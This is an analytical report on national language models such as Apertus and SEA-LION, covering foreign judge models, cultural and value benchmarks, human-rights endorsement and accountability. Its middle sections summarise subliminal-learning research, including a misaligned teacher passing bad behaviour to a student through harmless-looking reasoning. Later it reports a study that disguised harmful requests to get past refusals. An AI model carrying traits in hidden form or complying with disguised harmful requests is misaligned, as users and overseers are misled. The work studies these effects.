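The larger Apertus learned most directly from Qwen. Twelve of the 24 models that supplied answers for its first round of preference training were Qwen models. Adding up the published shares of preferred and rejected answers gives this result:

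| Family | Models in the pool | Share of preferred answers, % | Share of rejected answers, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 12 | 76.3 | 13.8 |
| Mistral (French) | 6 | 19.7 | 22.5 |
| EuroLLM | 3 | 2.5 | 39.9 |
| Others | 3 | 1.5 | 23.8 |

Training therefore moved the Swiss model towards Chinese answers and away from European ones, mostly because of differences in quality. The smallest EuroLLM, with 1.7 billion parameters, wrote nearly all the rejected EuroLLM answers and received the lowest average score of any model. But the judge, Qwen3-235B, also wrote 21.6 per cent of the preferred answers, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have favoured its own answers. It gave a newer Qwen model a slightly higher average score, yet chose that model's answers less often than its own. About 87 per cent of the preferred answers scored between 4.9 and 5 out of 5, so a very small bias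 could have determined many of its choices.

The smaller Apertus model did not go through this round and was trained on its own answers, with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. Qwen also wrote the charter feedback, because the domestic alternative, self-criticism by Apertus, had reduced mathematical performance too much.

Licences probably explain some of the reliance on Chinese models. Hernández-Cano and colleagues excluded post-training data with restrictive licences, and companies such as OpenAI forbid customers to use the answers of their commercial models to train competing ones. A team that respects both rules has to choose among open-weight models, and many of the best are Chinese. These licensing rules have therefore helped determine whose judgement shapes the model, though probably nobody intended that.

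Less is documented about the other national models. Falcon's chat versions were trained partly on conversations generated by ChatGPT. Human writers produced two of the three public collections of example answers used for GPT-SW3, the oldest of the five models, so it may have taken the least from foreign models. OpenEuroLLM trained its own weights and has not yet released a model that required a judge.

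### SEA-LION's changing starting model

AI Singapore has changed SEA-LION's starting model more often than Singapore has changed its prime minister.

| Version | Date | Starting model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Late 2023 | None |
| 2 | July 2024 | Meta's Llama 3 |
| 3 | November 2024 | Google's Gemma 2; later also Llama 3.1 |
| 4 | August 2025 | Google's Gemma 3 |
| 4, Qwen edition | Late 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3-32B |
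| 4.5 | May 2026 | A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters |
| 4.8 | September 2026 | A model from NVIDIA |

The Carnegie Endowment reports that AI Singapore trained version 1 from scratch largely to make sure it used only copyright-free material. Adapting a model whose developer kept its training data secret could have caused legal trouble later. AI Singapore gave up that assurance when it built version 2 on Llama, because Meta doesn't publish Llama's training data.

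Stated reasons for the later changes are harder to find. One likely reason is that training from scratch takes so much data and computing, which the Carnegie study finds is why developers in the region mostly adapt existing models. Another is that AI Singapore chose whichever open model was strongest in the languages it needed. Neither reason concerns political values. The plan to build a release on Apertus would have differed in that AI Singapore could again have checked the training data for copyright, because Apertus's data is public.

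Version 1 was trained from scratch, but 64 per cent of its training data was in English and only 13 per cent in Southeast Asian languages, according to the Carnegie study. Llama 2's share of Southeast Asian text was far smaller, at less than 0.5 per cent. A team that trains its own weights doesn't inherit another developer's decisions, but it still has to draw on the available text, much of which is American.

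By 2024 a quarter of the new language models in Southeast Asia used Qwen. The Carnegie study raises the concern that Qwen's views are filtered to suit the Chinese government, and notes that any model trained on Chinese-language text could have the same problem. SEA-LION has the further difficulty that its starting model changes often. If the starting model largely determines SEA-LION's answer on Taiwan, that answer could have changed in late 2025 and again in September 2026 without anyone in Singapore deciding that it should.

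### When Apertus names the wrong maker

Xu and colleagues report that Apertus 1.5 sometimes names another company as its creator, especially in languages with little training data. This is the clearest sign of foreign influence on Apertus. Version 1.0 did not make this mistake, and the team carefully checked the post-training data and found no other company's identity in it.

They suggest two sources: web text written by other models, which was in Apertus's pretraining data, and the public collections of reasoning by other models. The web text falls outside the four routes, since no developer chooses to use the models that wrote it as upstream models. A gap in the training examples also contributes. About 250,000 of them refer to Apertus by name, mostly in their system prompts, but none directly teaches the model to say who made it. Without a firm answer, a model may give the company name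 that most often follows such a question on the web.

Foreign values could enter a model the same way as the wrong name, but a slightly foreign view of property rights or religion would be much harder to notice.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

To explain how an identity could survive the removal of every mention of it, the Apertus team cites research on what its discoverers call subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, ran an experiment that is easy to describe:

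1. They told a model, the teacher, to love owls.
2. They had the teacher continue lists of numbers, and removed anything that referred to the trait.
3. They fine-tuned a second copy of the same original model, the student, on those numbers.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal.

The student chose owls more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before training. The effect also appeared when the teacher produced computer code or written reasoning instead of numbers. In one test, the teacher was a model trained to behave badly. The researchers kept only the teacher's reasoning that was correct and looked harmless, and the student still learned to behave badly.

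A theorem explains part of this. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same parameters, and a small change *d* to the teacher's parameters gives it the trait. The teacher's output on a given input then differs from the student's by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* describes how the outputs respond to each parameter. A small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's parameters by a positive multiple of *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The inner product of that step with *d* is a positive multiple of |*Jd*|², which can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input. Anthropic stresses in its summary that both models must have the same starting point. Otherwise, the two models have different matrices and the argument fails.

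Apertus doesn't share a starting point with Qwen or Kimi, so it ought to be fairly safe from this mechanism, while a SEA-LION built on Qwen and trained on Qwen's answers would be exposed. But experiments on different starting points disagree:

- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested number lists between Qwen and OLMo, an American open model, and found no transfer in either direction.
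- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used a million number lists from a Qwen model told to love cats. A Qwen student then named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers and a Llama student in a few per cent, up from none in 1,000.
- *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found statistically significant transfer of preferences for trees and colours between small models with different starting points, including models of different families.

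Transfer between model families seems to be real but much weaker, at least when the training data consists of numbers. A dissenting paper, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. If that is right, the experiments may be weak evidence about training runs that change the whole model.

### Speaking like another model

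Identity can also spread through ordinary prose, apparently by a different mechanism. In *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred*, Ziqian Zhong (2026) collected several commercial models' answers to 1,000 everyday requests, such as questions about a text, and removed everything that mentioned a model or a company. He then fine-tuned open models on the answers and asked them 22 questions about their identity, eight times each.

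The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo called itself Claude, Anthropic's model, 2.8 per cent of the time after training on answers by people and 52.8 per cent of the time after training on answers by Claude Sonnet 4. Training on GPT-4o's answers increased how often it claimed to be GPT from 45.5 to 70.5 per cent, but training on answers by Gemini, DeepSeek and the newer GPT-5.5 had little effect.

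Zhong attributes the effect to pretraining, where models learn what Claude's prose looks like and that its writer is called Claude. When he had the answers rewritten in the broken English of a cartoon caveman, the effect almost vanished in two of three models. The effect was also stronger in models with more recent pretraining data, which contains more AI-written text. This explanation fits Apertus reasonably well, since version 1.5 was pretrained on trillions more tokens. But the team also added a lot of reasoning text from foreign models to that version, so comparing it with 1.0 can't separate the two causes.

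Telling the upstream model to write as somebody else may not remove its influence. A follow-up post, *Models inherit the writer, not who the writer was imitating*, describes 36 training runs in which GPT, Claude and Gemini models imitated one another. The students' prose moved noticeably towards the imitated model, but the rate at which they claimed to be that model rose by only 0.3 percentage points. They still named the real writer's family far more often than models trained on human answers did. The Apertus team similarly gave foreign models a persona based on the charter for version 1.0, and for 1.5 it told the models rewriting the non-English conversations that they were Apertus. The follow-up's results suggest such instructions could easily make a Qwen model sound more Swiss without removing whatever marks its text as Qwen's.

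The origin of an influence may also be impossible to trace. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), a study of how to identify a model's teacher, assumes that most leading models may already have learned from one another. A trait that Apertus picked up from Qwen could have originated in an American model.

### Whether political positions travel too

Zhong ran the test most relevant to national models. He took a large Qwen model that claimed to be Claude 40 per cent of the time after training on Claude's answers, and asked it 20 questions on subjects sensitive in China, five times each. It still gave Qwen's answers. All five of its replies about Taiwan called the island an inalienable part of China, while all of Claude's and GPT-4o's replies described the island's status as complex.

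So the training changed the model's name but not its political answers. This supports the worry about a SEA-LION built on Qwen, because ordinary fine-tuning seems unlikely to change such answers. The result is mildly reassuring for Apertus, which has its own weights and uses Qwen for other jobs. But the test used only 1,000 answers, none of them chosen for its politics. Alibaba may also have trained Qwen specifically on these subjects, given the Chinese rules on AI services, and Apertus has had no such training that would make it resist outside influence. The opposite test, training Apertus on Qwen's answers, would be more informative.

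Deliberate training can change a starting model's position. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 on about 40,000 prompts covering subjects censored in China, and reported that the new version answered questions about them. AI Singapore could retrain Qwen in a similar way, but it would first have to decide what SEA-LION should say about Taiwan, and Singapore's official instructions for the model don't cover such questions.

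Political attitudes can also pass between model families through normal-looking text. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a post by researchers at LASR Labs, reports transferring favourable attitudes to Catholicism, the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan and Stalin under certain conditions. The researchers gave the teacher models these attitudes deliberately, so the result shows that such transfer is possible, but not that a team would cause it by accident. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Yiqiao Zhong, 2026) reports that student models sometimes develop a preference that resembles the teacher's without being the same. A test for accidental transfer would therefore have to cover a fairly wide range of attitudes. For example, a model might pick up a general deference to governments from Qwen and still give a balanced answer on Taiwan.

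### A foreign judge with a Swiss text

The best reply to these concerns is that a foreign model can judge answers by standards the country wrote itself. Liechtenstein appoints Swiss and Austrian lawyers to its constitutional court, and few people think this makes its law less its own. The judges apply a text that Liechtenstein wrote. Similarly, a Qwen model can check whether an answer explains both sides of a dispute, as the charter requires, even if the model doesn't share the charter's values.

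This reply is convincing for definite rules, such as a clause requiring the model to separate facts from advocacy, which leaves a judge fairly little room for interpretation. It is less convincing for the rule against taking sides "too soon", because the judge has to apply its own standard of what is too soon. On Taiwan, the judge also has to decide whether there are two sides at all. A judge that treats the island's status as settled might mark down an even-handed answer as inaccurate under its reading of the charter.

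The reply also doesn't cover the general preference stage, where the charter score rose most and Qwen judged answers without being given any Swiss text. Only a tiny share of that stage's prompts can have been about contested politics, so the direct effect on such questions may be small. But any preferences Qwen had on other matters, such as how cautious or deferential an answer should be, applied to every question.

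The Apertus team has published what a researcher would need to test this experimentally. The simplest test, which requires no training, would take the answers on contested subjects from the public pool of more than six million, give them to judge models from China, the United States and France with the same instructions, and check whether the judges prefer different answers. If they nearly always agree, the judge's nationality hardly matters.

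If they disagree, the next step is to repeat the training. Checkpoints of the smaller Apertus are available from before each of the two alignment stages, so researchers could rerun the general stage with each of four judges: Qwen, an American model, a French one and Apertus itself. Three runs per judge would show how much the results vary by chance. The original run took less than 12 hours on 96 GPUs, so all 12 runs would take under 14,000 GPU hours, or about 0.15 per cent of the project's allocation.

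The charter stage needs one more comparison, in which each of the four judges works with the charter and with only a request to improve the answer. With three runs of each again, this would take 24 runs of about 256 GPU hours each. The prompts would have to include contested questions, because the judges' outputs would otherwise differ little. The team's English safety prompts mostly didn't include such questions.

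If the finished models differ on Taiwan, neutrality or face coverings when their judges had no charter, but agree when the judges had one, the Swiss charter determines the outcome and the foreign judge only applies it. If they differ just as much with the charter, choosing the judge is a decision about values, and whoever is responsible for such decisions should make it. People should rate the final answers, ideally in several languages, because using a judge model from any of these countries would reintroduce the same problem.

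## Whether national models give national answers

Training records can show which data, judges and starting weights developers used for a national model, but not whether the model suits people in the country. People who argue publicly for national models often assume that a domestic team will build one that reflects local life better than a foreign company's model does. Researchers have begun to test this assumption, though seldom on Apertus, GPT-SW3, SEA-LION, Prelude or Falcon, and home-built models have often done worse than foreign ones.

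### Ten models, six countries

*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025), from Seoul National University, is the most direct test. It compared ten models from 2024 in English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian. The paper uses "sovereign" loosely, and includes two models each from Alibaba and Mistral. The other sovereign models were HyperClovaX and Exaone, both from South Korean companies, Typhoon from Thailand, and AI Sweden's adaptation of Meta's Llama 3. Llama 3 itself and OpenAI's GPT-4o served as the comparison.

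The models answered 787 multiple-choice questions, mostly about society, history and geography, from citizenship tests, school and civil service exams and online quizzes. In one Korean question, they had to pick which of four festivals was not a major holiday under the Joseon dynasty. The models also wrote longer answers about practical situations, such as a business traveller trying to avoid offending people in Thailand. Fifteen native speakers, two or three from each country, rated these answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

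In the table, the exam score is the percentage of correct answers, and the cultural rating measures how well the longer answers fitted local norms.

| Test language | Best home-built exam score | Best foreign exam score | Best home-built cultural rating | Best foreign cultural rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English (US) | GPT-4o, 100.0 | Mistral-123B and Qwen2-72B, 99.0 | GPT-4o, 4.3 | Ministral-8B, 4.6 |
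| French | Mistral-123B, 95.2 | GPT-4o, 98.1 | Mistral-123B, 4.8 | GPT-4o, 4.9 |
| Chinese | Both Qwen2 models, 85.3 | GPT-4o, 81.7 | Qwen2-72B, 3.8 | GPT-4o, 4.2 |
| Korean | HyperClovaX, 71.7 | GPT-4o, 87.6 | HyperClovaX, 4.3 | GPT-4o, 4.8 |
| Thai | Typhoon, 45.8 | GPT-4o, 72.7 | Typhoon, 3.0 | GPT-4o, 4.0 |
| Norwegian | AI Sweden's model, 61.4 | GPT-4o, 95.0 | AI Sweden's model, 1.8 | GPT-4o, 5.0 |

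Domestic models came first in only two of the six exams. For the longer answers, raters in every country gave their highest cultural rating to a foreign model, and American raters gave theirs to a small French one. Some mistakes were basic, such as when Exaone, a Korean model, suggested that guests at a Korean wedding wear traditional dress, which they normally don't.

The home-built models did better at fiction. When asked to continue a passage from a famous novel, HyperClovaX scored 4.7 for cultural fit in Korean, against 4.3 for GPT-4o, and Mistral's large model tied with GPT-4o in French. Each country had two or three raters, who agreed with one another only moderately, so differences of a few tenths mean little, though the gap between 1.8 and 5.0 in Norwegian is harder to dismiss.

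### What local training added

GPT-4o is far more capable than the Thai and Swedish models, so their lower scores don't prove that local training is useless. Chae and colleagues therefore compared models' scores in their home languages, which averaged 77.3 per cent, with their scores in other languages, which averaged 65.0 per cent. With so few models, a gap of that size could have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.108).

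That comparison ignores that some of the exams were much easier than others. A fairer method predicts each model's home score from its average across all six languages and from how well all ten models did in its home language. In the published scores, the models did about 8 points better in their home languages than this method predicts. That is a real advantage, but it's much smaller than the 40-point gap between the averages of GPT-4o and AI Sweden's model.

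Even some of those 8 points are misleading. AI Sweden's model did 14 points better in Norwegian than predicted, but it answered one question fewer correctly than the unmodified Llama 3. It looks Nordic in this comparison because its scores in the other five languages were between 9 and 25 points below Llama's. Typhoon, also an adaptation of Llama 3, answered three fewer Thai questions correctly than the original.

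Local training can work better than this. SEA-LION 4.8 scored higher on culture than the NVIDIA model it started from in all seven languages its team tested. Chae and colleagues report that a later version of Exaone, with 32 billion parameters, scored 75.2 per cent in Korean, slightly ahead of a Llama model more than twice its size. A Norwegian exam is also a slightly unfair test of a Swedish organisation's model, although the model officially supports Norwegian.

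The safety results are more worrying. The researchers took ten harmful requests, on subjects such as crime and self-harm, and disguised each in 75 ways to get past a model's refusals. Llama 3 complied in 15.6 per cent of attempts. AI Sweden's model and Typhoon complied roughly two to three times as often, although both started from Llama. The rate ranged from 32 to 74 per cent among models from companies with a mainly domestic market. The study tested only one method of attack, on models that are now old, but earlier research also found that further training can weaken a model's refusals.

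A team building a national model can change the model's values without deciding to. Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse certain requests. AI Sweden then trained it further to improve its Nordic languages, and this training also removed some of that caution.

### Fluency, knowledge and values

Fluency in a language, knowledge of a culture and agreement with its values are separate things in a language model, but many claims about national models treat them as one. They are separate in people too. A French diplomat might speak perfect Thai, know exactly what Thai law says about insulting the king, and still think the law is wrong.

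The Thai ratings separate fluency from cultural fit. Llama 3 received the lowest possible score for fluency, 1.0, but 3.5 for cultural fit. Typhoon wrote much better Thai, scoring 3.0 for fluency, but it also scored only 3.0 for cultural fit. The figures are rough because only two people rated the answers, but a model can evidently give sensible advice about a country while writing its language badly.

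The exam questions don't measure values. An applicant can pass a citizenship test by knowing the law, even while disagreeing with most of it. The questions may also be a poor test of cultural knowledge. In *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) point out that facts about a country's history and geography are all over the web, so any large model picks them up. They also object to questions that name the country, because people who use a chatbot at home don't begin with "in Portugal". When a model is asked what a nuclear family is, they regard the answer "two parents and their children", which may seem neutral, as a sign that the model is out of step with Chinese culture.

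Branco and colleagues wrote a test to avoid these faults and report that it does distinguish models specialised in a culture from others. The exam results may therefore understate what local training achieves. A national model's main advantage could be the assumptions in its answers when the user hasn't mentioned a country.

Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), researchers at AI Singapore, argue in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* that neither facts nor survey answers are good substitutes for culture. They borrow the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's example of a twitch and a wink, which are the same movement of the eyelid but mean different things. In their view, cultural alignment exists only in particular conversations, not in a model as a whole. They recommend that researchers watch people use the models and ask what the answers meant to them.

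This is a reasonable account of culture, but it would make a national model's builders hard to hold accountable. If no overall score counts, a ministry can't tell whether this year's version is better than last year's. AI Singapore itself publishes culture scores for SEA-LION, so in practice it uses both approaches.

### How a survey becomes a test of a model

Most researchers measure values with questions from international opinion surveys. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) uses the European Social Survey. In one item, people rate the statement "Obedience and respect for authority are the most important values children should learn" from 1 (agree strongly) to 5 (disagree strongly).

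The researchers gave each model the statement, explained the scale and asked for a whole number. They did this 20 times and took the most frequent answer. They then compared it with each respondent's answer using this formula:

match = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of possible answers

If a Polish respondent answers 2 and the model answers 4, the match is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. Averaging the matches over all the questions gives a score for each person-model pair, and averaging those scores over people gives the model's score for a country or other group.

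Two models can get the same national score even when one takes a side and the other gives an answer that nobody holds. If half of a country's people answer 1 and half answer 5, a model that answers 1 has a match of 1.0 with half the population and 0.2 with the other half, which averages 0.6. A model that answers 3 has a match of 0.6 with everybody, so its average is also 0.6. In a country as evenly split as Switzerland was over face coverings, it may be possible to infer very little from such a score about which answer a model gives.

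A model that chooses the midpoint gets a higher score where opinion clusters around the middle. Two of the ten models that Wightman and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, tended to do this, and they had the two highest overall scores, 0.745 and 0.708. The researchers checked whether this tendency explained their main findings and concluded that it did not, but it makes the ranking of models hard to interpret.

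Refusals also distort the results. The main analysis leaves out eight questions that at least one model never answered, most of them about controversial topics or particular institutions. The test therefore has the weakest coverage of contested subjects, where a national model's values matter most.

Such surveys can also contradict the idea that models share the values of the country where they were made. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that GPT-4's answers to one questionnaire matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones. This could mean that GPT-4 holds rather Chinese values, but it is at least as likely that the questionnaire doesn't measure the same thing in models as in people.

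### Which comparisons survive a change of question

Good evidence supports that suspicion. Many psychological questionnaires include pairs of opposite statements, and people who agree with one normally disagree with the other. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study that gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. Scores on opposite statements were strongly negatively correlated in people (−0.69 to −0.82) but positively correlated in models (0.61 to 0.81), so models that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite too.

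GYROval uses 224 short scenarios instead of statements. Each scenario offers two defensible courses of action, and the model has to choose one. Half the scenarios set religious and traditional authority against a secular outlook, and half set obedience against personal freedom. A model's score is the share of its choices that favor the secular outlook or personal freedom. Didenko and colleagues tested 20 models, varying the topic and the model's role. They also tested 11 of the models with a Russian translation of the scenarios and with a second randomness setting.

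| What changed | Effect on the average score, from 0 to 1 |
| --- | --- |
| The model's role | 0.57 when acting for a user, 0.80 when judging someone else's behaviour |
| The topic | 0.55 for science, 0.76 for family |
| English to Russian | An average shift of about 0.03 to 0.04 |
| The randomness of the answers | No significant difference |

A model can therefore look much more liberal when it comments on a stranger's choice than when it makes a choice for its user. The effect varied widely between models. On the obedience scenarios, DeepSeek's score changed by only 0.07 between roles, while the score for GigaChat 2 Max, a Russian model, changed by 0.46.

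Comparisons between models were more stable than the scores themselves, but only at the extremes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role on both scales, and GPT-5 and Sonar Pro stayed in the bottom quarter on the obedience scale. Between the extremes, T-Lite, another Russian model, went from 19th to 4th when its role changed. A large difference, such as one model being far more secular than another, may well appear again with a new set of questions, but a difference of a few places in a ranking probably won't.

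Every scenario in these tests used the same template, so the tests varied the situation but not the wording. For the effect of rewording, Didenko and colleagues cite a study of 25 ordinary benchmark tasks, 15 of which had at least one pair of paraphrases that tended to reverse the ranking of the models. Research on cultural values has found that trivial changes of format can change a model's answers more than the differences between cultures do.

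GYROval is also flawed because its main test never swapped the order of the options. In 129 of the 141 scenarios where a simple check could identify the secular or freedom-minded option, that option came second, so a model that tends to pick the second option would look more liberal than it is. A small pilot found no substantial effect of order, but its details are lost.

The results are still useful for the question of nationality, since eight of the 20 models are Russian-built. Going by the published breakdown by role, the Russian models' average scores run from about 0.58 to 0.73, within the American models' range of 0.55 to 0.84. There is no sign of a distinct Russian set of values, at least on these scenarios. No human sample has answered them, so it is unknown where Russians themselves would score.

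### How much nationality explains

Even a perfect test would have to compare the model with something, and there may be no single set of "Swedish values" or "Singaporean values". Wightman and colleagues examined this with answers from 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel, collected in 2023 and 2024. They used ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and 15 traits of the respondents, including age, sex, education, income, occupation and religion.

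They then tried to predict how closely each person's answers matched each model's. Country alone explained between 7 and 28 per cent of the variation between people, depending on the model, which was about as much as all 15 traits together, or more. Country and traits combined explained between 28 and 43 per cent, leaving more than half of the variation unexplained. These figures describe how well people match a model, and country and traits might explain different shares of the variation in the values themselves.

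The gaps between countries hardly shrank when the researchers reweighted the samples to give every country roughly the same social mix, so they don't exist simply because some countries have more graduates or elderly people. Nationality therefore matters in its own right, and the critics who call it a mere statistical label are wrong.

How much country matters depends on what counts as a value. The full set of questions covers practical and political subjects such as trust in the European Parliament, the EU's future and climate change. On a subset of 21 questions about personal values, such as how much someone identifies with a description of another person, country explained much less for most of the models. A government has a fairly definite target if it wants its model to reflect national opinion about Europe, but a much vaguer one if it wants the model to reflect a national character.

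The models matched Swedes best and Bulgarians worst, with a gap of 0.09. Differences between social groups were smaller. The models matched rich people better than poor people, graduates better than people with little schooling, and non-religious people better than religious ones. Muslims had the worst match of any social group, at 0.035 below average.

So Swedes, who have paid for a national model, are among the people foreign models already match best, while Bulgarians would have more to gain from one. A European company doesn't seem to have an advantage either. Two versions of Mistral Medium matched the respondents slightly less well than DeepSeek's models, although another Mistral model came near the top. All the prompts were in English, and Mistral may not have tried to match European opinion, so this is weak evidence about what a publicly funded European model could do.

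### Whom to ask, and about which situations

Surveys also leave open whether people's general values predict what they want in a particular case. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* with more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in standard value questionnaires, then chose realistic situations they thought mattered in their culture, ranked the values at stake and wrote the answer they would want.

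People's questionnaire answers predicted the order of their priorities in these situations 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Priorities also changed with the subject. People put conformity ahead of self-direction on law and social justice, but put self-direction far ahead on personal life choices.

The Asian results cast doubt on governing a model through general principles. If they carry over to Switzerland, residents' approval of the Apertus charter is weak evidence of how they would want Apertus to answer a particular request.

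Choosing the sample is just as difficult. The average difference between demographic groups within one culture was 0.306 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.354 between cultures. A sample of young city dwellers could therefore misrepresent a country almost as badly as a sample of foreigners. The communities also differed in which situations they considered revealing. Singaporeans chose religion and politics each about two percentage points more often than the average of the four groups, so a test written in Tokyo might leave out subjects that Singaporeans care about.

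Yao and colleagues asked participants for their own values and for those they thought their community held, and the answers differed. People may describe an old norm that they no longer follow. When the researchers had language models play members of each culture, the results usually resembled what people believed about their community more than what they personally valued. The simulations also fitted adults under 45 better than older ones, and in Singapore they fitted the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. A team that simulates its citizens to save money would probably build a model that reflects what people think their community values more than what they value themselves.

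Preference data has a different weakness. Yao and colleagues studied why people in the PRISM conversations, which the Apertus team also used, preferred one answer to another. Only 11.4 per cent of the explanations mentioned agreement with the answer's values, while 55.7 per cent mentioned helpfulness. A reward model trained on choices like these therefore learns mostly what people find useful. People can also agree on an answer while holding different values. A participant in Singapore and one in China both wanted media companies to be held responsible for spreading misinformation, but the first cared about accuracy and the second about public order. A model trained only on their shared conclusion could disappoint one of them on another question.

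### When the majority is against a minority

A closer match with the public is sometimes clearly not an improvement, though all of this work treats it as one. Another item in the European Social Survey states that gay and lesbian couples should have the same right to adopt children as straight couples. In a hypothetical country where 70 per cent disagree strongly and 30 per cent agree strongly, a model that supports equal adoption rights would score 0.44 by the researchers' formula. If its builders retrained it to oppose those rights, its score would rise to 0.76.

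A gay teenager who asks that model about his future would get the majority's opinion from a chatbot his parents' taxes paid for. Wightman and colleagues acknowledge that a majority profile for a country disregards minority views. They also find that most models either refuse questions about gay rights or answer in favour of equality, which may partly explain why religious respondents match the models less well. Some of the mismatch that national models are supposed to correct may therefore come from foreign models' support for equal rights.

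Human rights are the obvious limit on majority opinion, and many constitutions already use them that way. But current models don't apply them consistently. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to help write 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The scenarios covered 24 of the declaration's articles, from slavery to cultural life, and translation brought the total to 1,152 in eight languages. The researchers prompted eleven models to evaluate the restrictions and used a judge model to score each answer from 1 (strong rejection) to 5 (strong endorsement).

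- Every model accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as education, more readily than limits on political and civil rights, such as a fair trial.
- Most models were more willing to accept restrictions in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5, the most extreme case, averaged 2.8 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi.
- For severe restrictions, a declared emergency raised acceptance, and a natural disaster raised it more than civil unrest did.
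- Some models gave noticeably different verdicts when they had to pick a number than when they wrote a paragraph.

Instructions had the largest effect. The researchers used a system prompt to tell the models to be staunch defenders of either individual rights or government authority. In English, scores under the two instructions differed by an average of 3.1 points on a scale four points wide. Google's Gemma 3 scored 2.3 without instructions and close to 5 when told to defend authority. Claude Sonnet 4 barely moved under the same instruction, staying at 2.4, though it was easier to steer in other languages.

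Governments may lawfully close roads after an earthquake, so a model that endorses a restriction isn't always wrong. Four people rated 20 of the scenarios, which gave a rough human standard. Nine of the eleven models differed significantly from them in written answers, mostly by accepting more restrictions. The translations were automatic, which may explain some of the differences between languages. The study didn't compare the models with public opinion in any country, so it can't show that matching majority opinion would make a model worse on rights.

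A model's training may offer little protection. With many of these models, one sentence in the system prompt would be enough to switch the answers from criticizing restrictions to supporting them. The language results also matter for national models, because their builders add training text in the languages where foreign models have had the least safety training. Nobody seems to have tested whether that extra text makes a model more or less protective of rights.

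Defenders of majority opinion can reasonably reply that human rights bodies disagree with one another, as they did over the French ban on face coverings, and that somebody has to decide what a right requires. Letting a foreign company's safety team decide for every country is hard to justify. But this argument supports having a country's courts and treaties set the limits, rather than an opinion poll. Polls are a better guide to questions where no one's rights depend on the answer, such as how formally a chatbot should address a stranger.

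### What a model's answers say about who governs it

A model can closely match a population that has no control over it. Norwegian raters gave GPT-4o a perfect score for cultural fit, but no Norwegian institution has any say in how OpenAI trains its models. Swedes were the best-matched people in Europe on ten models, none of which is controlled by a Swedish public body.

A poor match doesn't show a lack of accountability either. AI Sweden's adapted Llama did badly in Norwegian, but that reflects its size and training, and a parliament could have supervised the project closely and got the same result. Tests also can't show who wanted particular answers, such as Falcon's friendly ones about Abu Dhabi. Qwen does best on Chinese exams, which could be due to the quality of Alibaba's data, Chinese regulation or both.

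Behavioural tests are better at checking what builders claim. If AI Singapore says a new version is closer to Indonesian users, researchers can ask the old version, the new one and the foreign model they were built on the same questions, vary the wording and order, and see whether the difference persists. If a ministry promises that a model will treat religious minorities fairly, researchers may be able to check this with separate results for those minorities, but not with a national average alone. No published study seems to have run such tests on all five national models.

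Someone has to choose the target before running such a test. Switzerland would have to decide whether to include residents who can't vote, and Singapore whether to include Indonesians. Both would also have to choose between what people value themselves and what they think their neighbours value, and decide which subjects to leave to the courts. Researchers can measure how much each choice changes the result, but those measurements can't settle which choice is right. So far researchers have mostly made these choices themselves, usually when they picked a questionnaire.

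## Who can challenge a value decision, and with what effect

Bovens's definition of accountability gives three questions for any decision about a model's values: who can ask the builders to explain it, who can judge the explanation, and who can impose consequences. The table applies these questions to the five projects. An empty cell means no document supports an entry.

| Model | Who can ask | Who can judge | Who can impose consequences | Documents |
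| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus | ETH Board, which supervises both universities | ETH Board | Parliament, through funding; CSCS, through computing grants | Swisscom; Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-SW3 | Anyone with a concern, by contacting Lindholmen Science Park | | Vinnova, by refusing further grants | AI Sweden; Vinnova |
| SEA-LION | Members of Singapore's Parliament | Parliament | National Research Foundation, as funder | MDDI; TechNode Global |
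| OpenEuroLLM | European Commission | The Commission's reviewers and auditors | The Commission, by cutting or ending the grant | Standard EU grant terms |
| Falcon | Abu Dhabi's Executive Council, every three months | Executive Council, which approves strategy and budget | The council's chairman, who appoints ATRC's board | Government of Abu Dhabi |

Fourteen of the 15 cells have an entry, which makes the projects look more accountable than they are. Nearly all the powers belong to public bodies and concern money, appointments or strategy. The general public can use only the contact point for GPT-SW3, which leads to the company that wrote the model's terms of use. None of these documents records any of the bodies using its power over a decision about values.

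### What an outsider can find out

People can only object to a decision they know about, and the Apertus team discloses far more than the other models' developers do. Xu and colleagues list every training dataset with its licence and version. The team has also released its code, checkpoints from the stages after pretraining, the charter and the judge models' instructions. It withholds the criteria for its manual safety review, which could help someone misuse the model, but will send the review's report to people who ask.

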